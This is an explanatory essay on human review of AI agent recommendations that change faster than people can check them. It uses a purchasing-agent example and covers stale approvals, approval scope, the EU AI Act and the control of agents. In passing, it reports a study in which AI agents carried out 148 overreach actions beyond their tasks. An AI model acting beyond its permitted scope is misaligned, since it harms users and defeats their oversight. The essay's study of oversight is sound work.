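# Human oversight of AI recommendations that change faster than people can review them

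## Recommendations that change during review

People often oversee an automated system by reviewing the actions it recommends, and an action goes ahead if the reviewer approves it. This is simplest when the recommendation stays the same during the review. But some systems recompute their recommendations every few seconds from new data, while a careful review takes minutes. By the time the reviewer approves an action, the software may be recommending something else, the facts behind the recommendation may have changed, or an engineer may have modified the software.

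For example, a software agent that buys a component for a manufacturer might rank five suppliers by price, stock and delivery time, and update the ranking every 20 seconds. A reviewer must approve each order and needs three minutes to check the top supplier. The agent re-ranks the suppliers nine times in those three minutes, but most re-rankings leave the top supplier unchanged. In a quiet market, the top supplier changes on average once every five minutes (one re-ranking in 15), so the reviewer can expect 0.6 changes during a review. In a busy market, it changes on average once a minute (one re-ranking in three), so the reviewer can expect three changes.

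Extra reviewers would solve only part of this problem. One reviewer can examine 20 rankings an hour and the agent produces 180, so nine reviewers working in rotation could examine them all. But each reviewer would finish three minutes after the ranking appeared, and by then the agent would have produced nine newer ones.

Recent writing on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own, mostly stresses the volume of material to review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users facing masses of intermediate actions and outputs, "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and adds that the activity compounds with the number of agents. Delay is a separate problem, because even a reviewer with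 only one order to check all day can approve a supplier that is no longer the right one.

### Three sources of change

The top-ranked supplier can change because circumstances change, as when Supplier A raises its price or sells the last of its stock, perhaps to the purchasing agent itself. It can also change because the system receives new information about circumstances that have stayed the same. Finally, it can change because somebody alters the system by installing a new model, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or rewriting its instructions.

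The distinction between a change in the world and new information about it comes from logic. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, asked how a knowledge base, a store of facts in a formal language, should incorporate a new fact. They called it an *update* when the world has changed, such as when somebody's salary rises by 5%, and a *revision* when the fact is new information about a static world. Earlier logicians had proposed postulates for rational revision, such as that the new fact must follow from the revised knowledge base. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that these postulates needed drastic modification to describe updates.

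This difference affects whether it helps to order sooner after an approval. Suppose the reviewer approves Supplier A at 11:58 and A raises its price at noon. The approval was right when the reviewer gave it, and an order at 11:59 would have been a good one. Suppose instead that at noon the agent receives an inspection report showing that A's factory failed a safety test last month. The approval was reasonable on the evidence but mistaken from the start, and a quicker order would only have committed the manufacturer sooner. Shortening the gap between check and order therefore helps when circumstances may change, but not when information is missing, in which case a pause might even be the better policy.

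Revising and updating beliefs are formally closer than the examples suggest. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (2023) confirms an earlier finding that, for one fixed body of beliefs, they are much the same operation. The reviewer also has difficulty distinguishing them, because a price rise and a late inspection report both appear on the screen as a new name at the top. The reviewer would need a record of why the ranking changed to tell them apart.

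A shopping experiment gives evidence that a change to the system alone can reorder the options. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an AI model looks at a page of eight products and puts one in the basket. During the project, Google replaced one of the models under test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, with the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products and details, shuffling only the positions on the page. The favourite product changed in several categories. In office lamps it went from Torchstar to Sunmory, and in toilet paper it went from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The new version clearly favoured products in the top row, which the old one had slightly disfavoured.

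Changing the instructions also had a large effect. Under the ordinary prompt, the estimates of Allouah and colleagues imply that a 10% price cut raised the odds of a product's selection by about a fifth for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. When the prompt told the models to ignore position and put price first, the same cut raised the odds by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 165% for GPT-4.1. These were 2025 models making single choices among consumer goods, with no human reviewer, so the figures don't show how often an upgrade would overturn a ranking of industrial suppliers. They are still a reason not to assume that a ranking will stay the same because the suppliers have not changed.

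Developers will seldom replace a model during a three-minute review. A replacement matters more for approvals that stay in force for days or weeks, and the reviewer is badly placed to notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for oversight in which some people check single outputs in real time, while others, such as the developers, monitor the system's aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign it where necessary. Under this framework, the developers could replace the model behind a ranking while a reviewer still relied on an approval of the old model's work, unless someone had arranged to tell the reviewer.

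### In the loop and on the loop

How much a late approval matters depends on whether the system needs approval to act. A *human in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it, while a *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

The term "human in the loop" comes from several fields, which explains some of the confusion around it. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses serve as training data. In the weapons debate, Human Rights Watch published an early definition of "human on the loop" in 2012, describing on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. It counted some of these as out-of-the-loop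 weapons in effect, because the supervision was so limited.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes when to use a human in the loop and when to use a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, actions must come slowly enough that both the person and the software know the state of the system, and the person must have time to evaluate what the software recommends. Hobbs and Li suggest trajectory planning as a suitable task. A human on the loop suits situations in which human decisions may be too slow and not every decision needs approval. The purchasing agent does not meet the conditions for a human in the loop, at least in a busy market. Its reviewer has time to evaluate a recommendation, but no longer knows the state of the market after doing so.

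Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having a person on the loop, not just in the degree of human involvement. A person in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning that the process cannot produce any output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is *corrective*, meaning that the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels of an influential ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. If the reviewer is away, the suggestion is therefore carried out only at level 6.

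A person's role can differ between parts of the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The purchasing reviewer must approve orders at the end of the process, but the ranking keeps running without waiting for approval, so an approval may no longer match the current recommendation.

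Baum and Laux also hold that oversight, in the sense required by regulation such as the EU's AI Act, is a corrective role. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. The distinction is partly a matter of definition. A reviewer who really examines each order is surely doing some overseeing, and Baum and Laux allow one person to be both in the loop and an overseer, though they warn that this creates conflicts of interest and a tendency to over-trust the machine. Their warning about approval without judgment holds under either definition, and it applies strongly to a reviewer who has three minutes' work to do and gets a new ranking every 20 seconds.

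### Why speed moves people from approving to correcting

A gate makes the whole process run at the reviewer's pace. The purchasing agent can rank suppliers 180 times an hour, but one reviewer can approve at most 20 orders in that time, each based on facts at least three minutes old. If the manufacturer wants orders to follow the current ranking, the obvious solution is to let the agent order by itself while the reviewer watches. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the commercial reason for using agents, which is that they work autonomously.

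*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, offers some evidence that experienced users oversee the agent differently from new users. The agent asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

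That reading is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Corrections and missing technical context accounted for 32% of the interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had what they needed. The figures also don't isolate speed, since experienced users may trust the agent more or just dislike the default setting. A second comparison in the same analysis offers stronger evidence. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models directly, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's first explanation is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the steps multiply, though it adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

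Letting a reviewer stop recommendations instead of having to approve each one does not give back the missing time. If the purchasing agent announced each order 20 seconds before placing it, a reviewer who needs three minutes could object only on a hunch. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for the driver to correct. The driver may still be able to set the braking thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux call *anticipatory* involvement. They contrast it with *synchronous* involvement, in which the person can act before the output takes effect, and *asynchronous* involvement, in which the person reviews afterwards and can only improve later decisions. Involvement was asynchronous in the study by Faas and colleagues, where eight tutors read logs of students' past conversations with an AI learning assistant. Baum and Laux expect that AI agents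 may act too fast for people to correct them either in real time or afterwards, but that constraints set in advance may still work. They offer this as a direction for further work and do not test it.

### Terms, and two questions

A few more terms recur in what follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The option, ranking or plan that a system currently proposes | The latest ranking of the five suppliers |
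| Snapshot | A fixed record of a recommendation and the facts it rested on at one moment | The ranking, prices and stock at the start of the review |
| Review time | How long a person needs to examine one recommendation properly | Three minutes |
| Execution | The moment at which an approved action takes effect | The order reaches the supplier |
| Approval age | The time between observing the facts behind an approval and acting on it | At least three minutes |
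| Stale approval | An approval that was right when given but would no longer be right at execution | Approval of Supplier A, whose price then rose |
| Validity horizon | An estimate of how long an approval will stay right | Longer in the quiet market than in the busy one |
| Batch review | Review of a fixed set or snapshot at set intervals | The reviewer examines one saved ranking every hour |
| Continuous review | Review of recommendations one by one as they arrive, also called streaming review | The reviewer takes up each new ranking as it appears |
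| Approved limits | Bounds set in advance within which a system may choose and act without asking again | Any of three named suppliers, below a set price |

The ideas of approval age, stale approval and validity horizon come from *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026). They studied software that monitors and adjusts itself, with a large language model approving each adjustment, but they note that the hazard extends to any delayed approver whose verdict rests on a changing state. That includes a human reviewer. They count the age from the observation because facts go out of date during the check as well as after it. If a reviewer approves an order three minutes after the observation, the order rests on three-minute-old information even if it is sent immediately.

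Shraga and colleagues require an approver to determine whether an action is acceptable when checked and whether the approval is still valid when the action happens. The action stays fixed in their tests, so what was approved is clear. It is less clear in the purchasing review, because Supplier A ranked first when the review began and Supplier B ranked first when the reviewer clicked to approve. The reviewer may have approved Supplier A, whichever supplier ranks first, or the agent's ranking method.

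Recommendations that change faster than people can review them therefore require a check that each approval still holds when the action happens, and that check depends on what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer approved Supplier A at a stated price, the approval holds as long as A keeps to that price, even after B rises to the top. If the reviewer approved A as the best of the five, the approval no longer holds once B ranks first.

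## What a person has approved: an option, a ranking, limits or a procedure

Suppose the purchasing agent's ranking at 11:55 puts Supplier B first, with 1,000 units at £10 each. The reviewer checks it and clicks "approve" at 11:58. That approval could apply to any of at least four things. The first is a named option, an order for 1,000 units from B at £10 each. The second is the whole ranking, so that the order passes to the next supplier if B cannot fill it. The third is a set of limits, such as any of three named suppliers at up to £10.50 a unit. The fourth is the procedure, meaning the model, instructions and data behind the rankings, together with whatever rankings they produce.

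| Object of approval | What is fixed | What may still vary | What voids the approval | What the reviewer had to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named option | Supplier B, £10, 1,000 units | The rest of the ranking | B changes its price or terms, or runs out of stock | Supplier B and its offer |
| Whole ranking | The order of the five suppliers | Which supplier fills the order, if those above it cannot | A change in the order, or a new supplier | How the suppliers compare with one another |
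| Limits | Three suppliers, a top price, a quantity | The agent's choice within them | A change in the facts behind the limits, such as a failed inspection at one of the three | The worst order that the limits allow |
| Procedure | The model, its instructions and its data sources | Every ranking and every order | A change to any of these, or a market unlike the one in which someone tested them | How the method performs over many cases, including its failures |

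Approving a named option is easiest for the reviewer, but the approval can stay in force after the option is no longer a good choice. If D drops its price to £8 at 11:59, the approval still covers an order from B at £10, though the reviewer probably wouldn't approve that order now.

Approving a ranking takes longer than approving one option because the reviewer has to check every supplier on the list. If each check takes three minutes, five suppliers take 15, and the agent re-ranks them 45 times in that period. A reviewer will probably study the top supplier and glance at the runner-up, which amounts to approving a named option with a fallback. A strict approval of the ranking would also lapse when the fourth and fifth suppliers swap places, which makes no sense for a single order. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to state which positions matter.

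A reviewer who approves limits does not have to predict the agent's choice, but must be willing to accept the worst one they allow, such as 1,000 units at £10.50 from the slowest of the three suppliers. A cap on each order also does not limit the number of orders. Limits can also be too broad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for an AI agent in advance, deciding for each category of consequence whether the agent could act, had to ask or must never act. Three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so "allow" could let through unwanted actions and "never" could block useful ones. The study suggests narrower rules that specify the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data.

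Approving a procedure is the most demanding kind of approval, and three minutes spent on Supplier B are a poor basis for it because they test the method on only one case. It is also hard to notice when such an approval lapses. When a new Gemini version changed the favourite products in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, the product pages would not have shown why.

Products for supervising AI agents already let people approve several of these things, sometimes together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that many products ask the user to approve single actions. Others ask the user to approve an expansion of what the agent may do, or a whole plan instead of its steps. Devin, a coding agent, has separate checkpoints for the plan and the finished code change, so approving the plan does not commit the user to the code. *PegasusAI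 Studio* (2026), a platform on which AI agents help scientists run computing workflows, combines limits with named options. By default, the agent may change files and run commands inside the user's own project, but it must ask before submitting each workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

### Two readings of "the top recommendation"

A reviewer who says "I approve the top recommendation" might mean the supplier ranked first at that moment, or whichever supplier is ranked first when the agent places the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces the same ambiguity with an example from W. V. Quine, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". Ralph may believe only that spies exist, or he may believe that a particular person is a spy. Philosophers call a belief about a particular thing *de re* and a belief about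 whatever fits a description *de dicto*.

Keith Donnellan drew a related distinction between two uses of a description, which deRosset (2024), in *Donnellan*, illustrates with the sentence "Smith's murderer is insane". A speaker who uses the description *attributively* makes a claim about "whoever or whatever is the so-and-so", here whoever killed Smith. A speaker who uses it *referentially* has a particular person in mind, perhaps the man in the dock, and uses the description to help the audience identify that person.

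In the purchasing example, suppose that D cuts its price to £9.50 at 11:57 and moves to the top of the ranking, and that the agent places the order at 11:59. The order goes to B and costs £10,000 if the reviewer approved that particular supplier, but it goes to D and costs £9,500 if the reviewer approved whichever supplier ranks first. Approval by description saves £500 here, but it can bypass the reviewer's checks, because the agent ranks suppliers only on price, stock and delivery time. If the reviewer spent the three minutes confirming that B holds a current safety certificate, the order goes to D without anyone having checked D's certificate.

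The readings diverge more often in a busy market. In the quiet market, one re-ranking in 15 changes the top supplier, so if re-rankings are independent, B stays on top through all nine with probability (14/15)⁹, or about 54%. In the busy market, one in three changes it, and the probability is (2/3)⁹, or under 3%. The readings agree somewhat more often than these probabilities suggest, because B may lose the top place and regain it. A company could therefore use an ambiguous button for months in a quiet market and discover the problem only when the market became busy.

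The two readings also call for different evidence. The Encyclopedia describes Sally, who believes on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, but intuitively Sally has no belief about Bill himself. Brenda does, because she has watched from her hotel window as he enjoyed himself. A reviewer who has examined B has evidence about B itself, as Brenda has about Bill. A reviewer who trusts the ranking method on its record is like Sally, and may have excellent grounds for that trust without knowing anything about D.

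Can we infer that this reviewer approved D? Some philosophers accept the corresponding inference about belief, and would say that Sally believes of Bill that he is happy. David Kaplan, in early work, rejected it and required the believer to have a more vivid acquaintance with the person. The permissive view would be bad for oversight, because a company could claim that its reviewer had vetted a supplier whose name the reviewer never saw. It's better to distinguish authorising from examining. The reviewer did not examine D, but did authorise the order from D if the approval was for whichever supplier came top.

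An approval can still be ambiguous when it names the supplier. In another of Quine's examples, Ralph sees a man sneaking about at night and takes him for a spy, but trusts the mayor, not realising that they are the same man. A reviewer might likewise approve "Supplier B" but refuse to deal with the firm that missed three deliveries last year, not knowing that B is that firm under a new name. What the reviewer approved then depends partly on the facts shown on the screen, which is a reason to record those facts with the supplier's name.

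The worst outcome is recording approval of a supplier nobody has examined, when nobody has decided to trust the ranking method either. The reviewer studies B, D moves to the top at 11:57, and the reviewer clicks at 11:58 with B still in mind. Software that takes the top row at the moment of the click will record an approval of D. But the reviewer means B, even though B is no longer on top, much as Donnellan held that a speaker can use "Smith's murderer" to refer to the man in the dock even if he is innocent. Unless the reviewer has evidence about the method and intends to rely on it, the software should treat the click as approval of the supplier the reviewer studied.

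### Tasks and routes in OPS-USERS

Around 2010, MIT researchers worked with Aurora Flight Sciences to build OPS-USERS, a planner for teams of unmanned vehicles. It put different decisions at different levels. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a simulated mission in which one operator supervises a boat and three aircraft, one of them armed. The vehicles search for moving targets and track those they find, and the armed aircraft engages hostile ones.

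The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan. The software proposes a set of tasks, and the operator can query the effect of adding a task before accepting or rejecting the plan. The vehicles receive only tasks from plans the operator has approved.

The vehicles then divide the tasks by auction. Each vehicle selects the bundle of tasks that gives it the highest reward, and bids on each task the amount that task would add to its plan's score. The vehicles exchange bids with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder. They repeat both steps until no two vehicles claim the same task, which took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. Vehicles can later swap tasks without asking the operator, because this repairs a plan faster than waiting for a person or a central planner.

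Each vehicle also chooses its own path. If it has no time to spare, it takes the quickest route to its next task. If it has spare time, it either waits near its last task or searches on the way, depending on a setting the operator chose before the mission. A searching vehicle looks four waypoints ahead, and the planner runs once a second.

The operator could not have approved the resulting routes individually, because most of them did not exist at the time of the click. The screen for comparing plans showed how much area each plan would cover and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it included. By design, it left out which vehicle would do what. The operator approved a list of tasks and whatever routes the planner would choose for them. This approval by description covers the routes only as far as the operator had reason to trust the planner. The designers set the other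 constraints on a route, such as avoiding obstacles and refuelling in time.

Suppose a vehicle flies low over a village on its way to an approved search area. The operator approved the search, the designers approved the path-finding method, and perhaps neither thought about the village. The flight was within the approval only in the sense that nothing on the task list ruled it out, so it would be misleading to say that the operator had judged it acceptable.

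The operator had a map of the vehicles and could respond indirectly to a bad search pattern by creating a search task elsewhere. The planner would then reallocate the vehicles to include it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator was in the loop for tasks and, indirectly, on the loop for routes. The operator could lose even this limited influence over routes, because the vehicles could continue with the plan if they lost contact with the ground station.

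Firing a weapon required approval beyond the operator's earlier approval of the task list. After the operator had classified a target as hostile, the armed aircraft followed it and waited for the operator to approve the weapon's release. The operator was therefore approving a named option, a strike on one identified target.

The division makes sense given how fast the recommendations change. Routes could change every second, while the system typically found an improved task plan about once every ten seconds. In their experiments, Cummings and colleagues held new plans back for at least about half a minute. A person therefore has a better chance of reviewing the task plans than the routes, but the operator's judgment covers less of what the vehicles do.

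### Responsibility for what happens after approval

When an approved order or route turns out badly, someone has to decide who is responsible. The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The high-risk categories include agents that sift CVs but might well not include agents that buy components.

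The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that allows people to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system must enable the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
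- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article mostly concerns what the overseer can know and do. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, or set how long an approval lasts. It specifies what must be approved only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed "that identification". They must approve the specific option, so confirming that the software usually identifies faces correctly would not be enough. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate.

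The principle of *meaningful human control* arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. It holds that people should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. The article proposes two necessary conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. An interview study with physicians,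 *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, quotes a stricter wording of the tracing condition from the 2018 article, which requires the outcome to be traceable to somebody's "proper moral understanding", so a name in a log would not be enough.

When recommendations change quickly, these conditions conflict. An approval of Supplier B at £10 is easy to trace, because one person studied B and agreed to the order. But it meets the tracking condition poorly if the order goes ahead after news that would have changed the reviewer's mind. Approving the procedure lets the agent respond to the market every 20 seconds, but it may be hard to find anyone who understood why the order went to D. Even a fast agent can fail the tracking condition. If the manufacturer cares about factory safety and the ranking leaves it out, an agent that follows every price change still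 does not respond to one of the manufacturer's reasons. In OPS-USERS, the routes responded to new facts within about a second, but one would have to trace them mainly to the designers.

Elish (2019) doubts that blame will follow control. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, despite limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

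One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, though its report also described systemic problems at the plant. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects that they were blamed while the people who had designed the control room, skimped on maintenance and regulated the industry loosely largely were not.

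Elish selected well-known accidents and studied the reactions to them, so her cases show that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does. The reviewer's situation closely resembles them. If the software records the top row at the moment of the click, the log will show that the reviewer approved D, and an investigator may never learn that the reviewer was studying B. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting autonomously where operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

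In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green objects to the many policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that a person has some oversight of the final decision. If people cannot oversee the algorithms as intended, these policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws. A click every three minutes could likewise reduce scrutiny of the purchasing agent. The company could point to a human approval for every order, and nobody would feel much need to check whether the ranking method was any good.

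Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) summarises draft European Commission guidelines, which state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. A company therefore cannot escape the EU's rules by adding a reviewer. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that oversight is instead a condition of complying with them. This only partly answers Green, because a condition that people cannot meet in practice may still reassure everyone. Article 26(2) of the Act helps somewhat. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that it makes the organisation using the system responsible for giving overseers competence, training, authority and support. That list does not include time, which the purchasing reviewer needs most.

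Defining and recording what each approval covers partly answers both Elish and Green. Suppose the record reads "B, £10, 1,000 units, on the facts of 11:55". If the agent then orders from D, the order is outside the approval, and responsibility lies with whoever built or configured the agent to place it. If B's certificate had expired and the reviewer could see this, the reviewer made a mistake. If the agent ordered within limits that were too loose, the person who set them should answer for it. If an engineer had replaced the model behind an approved procedure, the engineer or whoever failed to report the change should answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni et al., 2026) proposes an auditable chain of this sort, with separate entries for the recommendation, the decision and the action.

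Such a record has to be made at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion among users of a European Commission website, one participant asked whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overruled an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running and whether intervention was still possible. Another replied that later paperwork cannot reconstruct what the clinician saw or whether there was still time to intervene. These are practitioners' opinions, but the point seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a screen that changes every 20 seconds.

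Traceable responsibility can still be unfair. In the study of rules written in advance, the agent carried out 148 overreach actions under those rules. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. A good record would correctly trace most of the overreach to users' clicks, but it wouldn't show whether they had understood what they were approving. A company could also write the scope so broadly that every bad order fell within something the reviewer had signed, which would put the reviewer in Elish's crumple zone even though the records were good. The reply therefore works only if the scope extends no further than the reviewer could examine in the time available. In three minutes, the purchasing reviewer can probably examine one supplier at one price, and someone with more time and evidence would have to approve the ranking method.

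## How an approval goes out of date

Even an approval of one supplier at one price can go out of date before the order takes effect. Suppose the agent reads Supplier B's price and stock at 11:55 and ranks the suppliers a moment later. The reviewer checks B and clicks "approve" at 11:58, and the order reaches B at 11:59. The approval age at execution is four minutes, because it starts at the 11:55 observation. Any time the ranking spent in a queue before the reviewer opened it would count too. If the approval age started at the click, it would be one minute, whether the review had taken ten seconds or ten minutes.

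The observation itself can be older than it looks. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a crash in which a pilot using weather radar images in the cockpit flew into a developing rain shower. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the last three images should have displayed an age of one minute, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. Such displays measure age from when the provider assembles the image, and the radar scans in it are older. The purchasing agent has the same problem if B's website refreshes its stock figure only every five minutes. A figure read at 11:55 may describe the warehouse at 11:50, which would make the approval nine minutes old at execution.

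Facts can also change after the software has sent an approved action. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) replayed 42 scripted business cases through software that checks whether an earlier approval still holds. In one case, the approval was valid when the software sent the action, but the facts changed before the action took effect, and the software could only compensate for the result afterwards.

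### Wrong approvals and expired approvals

An order can turn out badly because the approval was wrong from the start or because it went out of date. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) draws this distinction for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. It calls an action stale only if a later change to the screen made it invalid, so a click that was a mistake from the start does not count.

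Both problems occur in an example from Bhadane and colleagues about insuring a commercial property worth $8.2 million. An AI agent summarizes three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary. This approval is invalid from the start because the rules require a senior underwriter for a property of that value. A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before the insurer commits itself, an inspection firm reports a fourth exception, and the senior underwriter's approval expires.

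In the 42 scripted cases, a single check at the time of the proposal caught all eight failures that were already present but missed all 15 approvals that later events invalidated. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and deliberately chose a comparison with only one check, so the result was bound to be lopsided. It still illustrates why reviewing a proposal more carefully does not prevent an approval from going out of date.

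The senior underwriter's approval either expired or was wrong all along, depending on what it is compared with. Bhadane and colleagues compare it with the case file, and by that standard it expired when the inspection report arrived. But if the fault had been in the building for years, the approval was mistaken about the building, though nobody could have known that from the file. Another of their examples is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 approves one at $4,800, and before payment a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. If the first estimate was too low, paying faster would only have settled the claim on the wrong figure.

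One valid approval can also make another expire. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested software that handles approvals for several sessions of an AI coding agent. While one session's change to a file was waiting for release, a second session got approval for its own change to the same file and saved it. When the first change came up for release, the software checked who was making it, which file and operation it involved, and whether the permission was current. The change passed these checks, but the software didn't check whether the file was still the version to which the approval applied, so the first change overwrote the newer version. Zhang and colleagues report one live run, which shows that this can happen but not how often. Two purchasing reviewers could cause the same problem by each approving an order for B's last 1,000 units.

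### The chance that nothing changes

A simple model from research on search engines gives a first estimate of how often an approval is still current when the review ends. Search engines keep copies of web pages that may change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes as a *Poisson process*, meaning at random moments, independently of earlier changes, and at a steady average rate λ. The chance of no change within a time t is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−λt).

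The same formula applies to the top supplier during a review of length r. In the quiet market, the top supplier changes on average once every five minutes, so λ is 0.2 per minute, and the chance that it doesn't change during a three-minute review is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. In the busy market, λ is 1 per minute and the chance is e^(−3), or about 5%.

The earlier calculation with nine separate re-rankings gave 54% and just under 3%. Those figures differ slightly from the Poisson results because in the Poisson model two or more changes sometimes fall in the same 20 seconds, which leaves more of the other intervals without any.

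| Time from observation to execution | No change, quiet market | No change, busy market |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 61% |
| 1 minute | 82% | 37% |
| 3 minutes | 55% | 5% |
| 4 minutes | 45% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | Under 0.01% |

An order that takes effect at 11:59 based on facts from 11:55 belongs in the table's four-minute row. A quicker reviewer could probably achieve little in the busy market, because the whole process from observation to execution would have to take about six seconds for a 90% chance of no change.

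Cho and Garcia-Molina also derived how long a copy has been out of date on average, counting from its first change and treating an unchanged copy as zero. At the end of a three-minute review, the average is about 45 seconds in the quiet market and two minutes in the busy one. A typical reviewer in the busy market therefore spends most of the review on a supplier that has already lost first place at least once.

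These figures assume the reviewer approved B as the best of the five. If the reviewer approved B at £10 regardless of its rank, the relevant rate is how often B changes its offer. If B does so once an hour on average, the chance of no change in three minutes is e^(−0.05), or about 95%, even if the top of the ranking changes every minute.

### Reversals, clusters and changes that do not matter

In the model, an approval is lost at the first change, but B may regain first place before the order goes out. Suppose only two suppliers trade first place, at random moments. The chance that B is on top at the end of the review is ½(1 + e^(−2λr)), which is 65% in the quiet market and 50% in the busy one. If each change instead picks one of the other four suppliers at random, the chances are 58% and 22%. The 5% for the busy market is therefore far too low as an estimate of how often the approved supplier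 is on top at the end.

Whether the approval should count again after such a reversal is a matter of policy. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a relevant change ends an approval permanently, even if the old value returns. This is the cautious choice, because a supplier that ran out of stock and then restocked may be selling a different batch.

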